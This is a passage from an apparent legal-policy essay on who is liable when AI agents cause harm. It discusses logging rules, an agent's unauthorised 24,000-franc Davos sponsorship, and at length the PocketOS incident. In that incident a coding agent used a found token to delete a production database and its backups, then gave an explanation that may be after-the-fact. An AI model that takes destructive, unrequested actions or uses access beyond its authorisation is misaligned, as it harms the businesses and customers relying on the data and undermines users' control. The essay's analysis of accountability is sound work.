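- Before an action that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or harmful to others, the agent must describe it and get confirmation.
- The agent must show how certain its recommendations are and what they are based on.
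- During long tasks, the agent must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- Whoever controls the logging must keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and those checks.

If the records are missing or selective, a court could treat this as evidence of a defective design. It could also presume that the missing records were unfavourable, or shift the burden of proof to the party that controlled them.

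Yao wants courts to use the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. For example, the New York Times reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court would ask whether Heyneman had set an overall goal, whether the logged steps connected that goal to the sponsorship, whether the agent had permission, and whether it had committed the money without confirmation. On Yao's analysis, a general request for meetings doesn't authorise such a payment. The company that built or deployed the agent may therefore be liable if it set no spending cap, unless the user had knowingly given the agent authority to pay.

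These questions don't settle who answers for the refund run. The retailer set the goal, every step worked toward it, and the agent had permission to pay. Only the confirmation is missing. The provider might say that the retailer should have switched on approvals, and the retailer might reply that the provider should have made them the default. The log can't settle that dispute, but the contract and the manual might.

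There is a good case for Yao's rule. The company that runs an agent can usually store a log cheaply, and the person the agent harms usually can't. If a missing log left the claimant without proof, keeping no log could be the company's best defence. Many companies also want these records for their own use. Elsayed and Jones report a survey of 370 executives in which 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and so has an interest in the result.

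Existing law is often more lenient. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit. A judge may presume that lost records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that never recorded its agent's queries hasn't destroyed any records, so the rule wouldn't apply to it, although Yao's proposal would because it treats poor logging as a fault in the product.

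But a log can be missing for innocent reasons. Data protection law may have required the company to delete it, or the company may have reasonably kept records of small transactions for only a month. A court that punished every gap would encourage companies to store far more personal data than they need. Control of the records is also often divided. The retailer has the queries, the model's provider has the readable reasoning, and the tool maker has its own audit log, so each should answer only for the records it could have kept.

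The rule could also work against the injured party. In the refund run, the retailer suffered the loss and controlled the log. If it deleted the log and then sued the provider, the court would presume against the retailer.

Yao's proposal is most convincing if the presumption covers only what the missing record would normally have shown. If a company requires approval for large payments and no approval is on record, a court could presume that nobody approved the payment. It would have no reason to also presume that the model was defective. Yao hasn't yet tested the proposal against court decisions, and it mainly concerns US law.

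### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud company. In the terms used for the refund run, PocketOS was the deployer, Cursor's maker and Anthropic were providers, and Railway was the tool maker.

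The founder, Jer Crane, published the most detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

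The agent then sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway's API required no confirmation and deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes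 once he and Crane were in contact.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but its agent had ignored its safety rules. Railway's API deleted production data without confirmation, its tokens had unlimited powers, and it kept backups on the same volume as the data. Crane left the model's responsibility for a later post. In the post, Crane comes close to admitting only one fault by PocketOS, storing the token, and says the company would never have done so had it known the token's powers.

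In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had called an old endpoint with a fully permissioned token. Abdelwahab took more of the blame on Railway's behalf in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that the API accepted an authenticated request as it would any other, but concedes that it deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

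ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but published no reply from either. Live Science was also still waiting for Anthropic's response when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists PocketOS as both the harmed party and the deployer. Both labels are accurate, because PocketOS suffered the loss but had also chosen the agent and left the token where the agent could access it.

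Other reports get basic facts wrong. Cursor belonged to a company called Anysphere, but Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operated it, and Leib calls it Railway's product. Crane and Railway both confirmed that the data was recovered, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Yet a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss", and Jarmak writes that the backups could not be recovered. Crane was also partly wrong to claim that backups had disappeared with the volume, because Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere.

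Such errors are common. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to compare 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. They had to correct 76, usually a number, a date or a model name, and two conflicted with their sources. In one, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

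### What the PocketOS record settles

Crane and Railway agree that the agent used an overly powerful token to delete a production volume, that nobody had asked it to, and that the API had no confirmation step and no way to undo the deletion. Like a shared login, the token alone doesn't show who sent the request, but neither side disputes that the agent did.

The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a confession. Landymore observed in Futurism that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own statements. A wrong guess about staging would explain the command, but a model could have written the same explanation afterwards without having made any such guess.

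The apology doesn't prove that the agent broke a specific rule either. The rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git manages versions of source code, and the agent deleted a cloud volume, which isn't a git command. The deletion clearly went against the rule's purpose, but Cursor's lawyers could argue that its wording doesn't cover it. Leung and colleagues repeat a report that the agent had instructions not to touch production, but Crane's post quotes no such instruction. As Jarmak notes, the public account doesn't reconstruct the instructions that reached the agent.

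Crane also doesn't say in the post whether anyone had set Cursor to run commands without asking. PocketOS would bear more of the fault if it had switched off approvals, and Cursor would bear more if approvals were on and the agent bypassed them. The full log could show which setting was in use.

Experiments could test some of the causal claims without the log. Wang and colleagues rebuild an incident offline, along with a control that lacks only the blamed cause, and run current models on both. For a model $M$, the effect of a hazard $H$ on the harm $h$ is

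$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \text{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \text{do}(\neg H)],$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard. One of their cases is a deletion from July 2025 by a coding agent from the company Replit, which the report blamed on a database shared between development work and the live site. Current models deleted the live data in about half of the runs with a shared database, and in none of 15 runs without one. Across their 108 replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the blamed cause and at most 1% without it.

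A similar test of the PocketOS incident could change only the token's permissions in one control and only the API's immediate deletion in another. Either change would probably have prevented the outage or shortened it to the time needed to undo the deletion. Both conditions would then have a degree of responsibility of 1. The result would show what to fix, but not whether Railway owed PocketOS a safer API or whether PocketOS should have kept a separate backup.

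The new liability rules would do little for PocketOS because it is a company and the data it lost was business data. AB 316 could work against it. If a rental business sued PocketOS under California law, PocketOS couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously, because PocketOS had used the agent. It could still argue that Cursor's maker and Railway were at fault, but it would need its contracts with both companies and the complete log of the run to do so.
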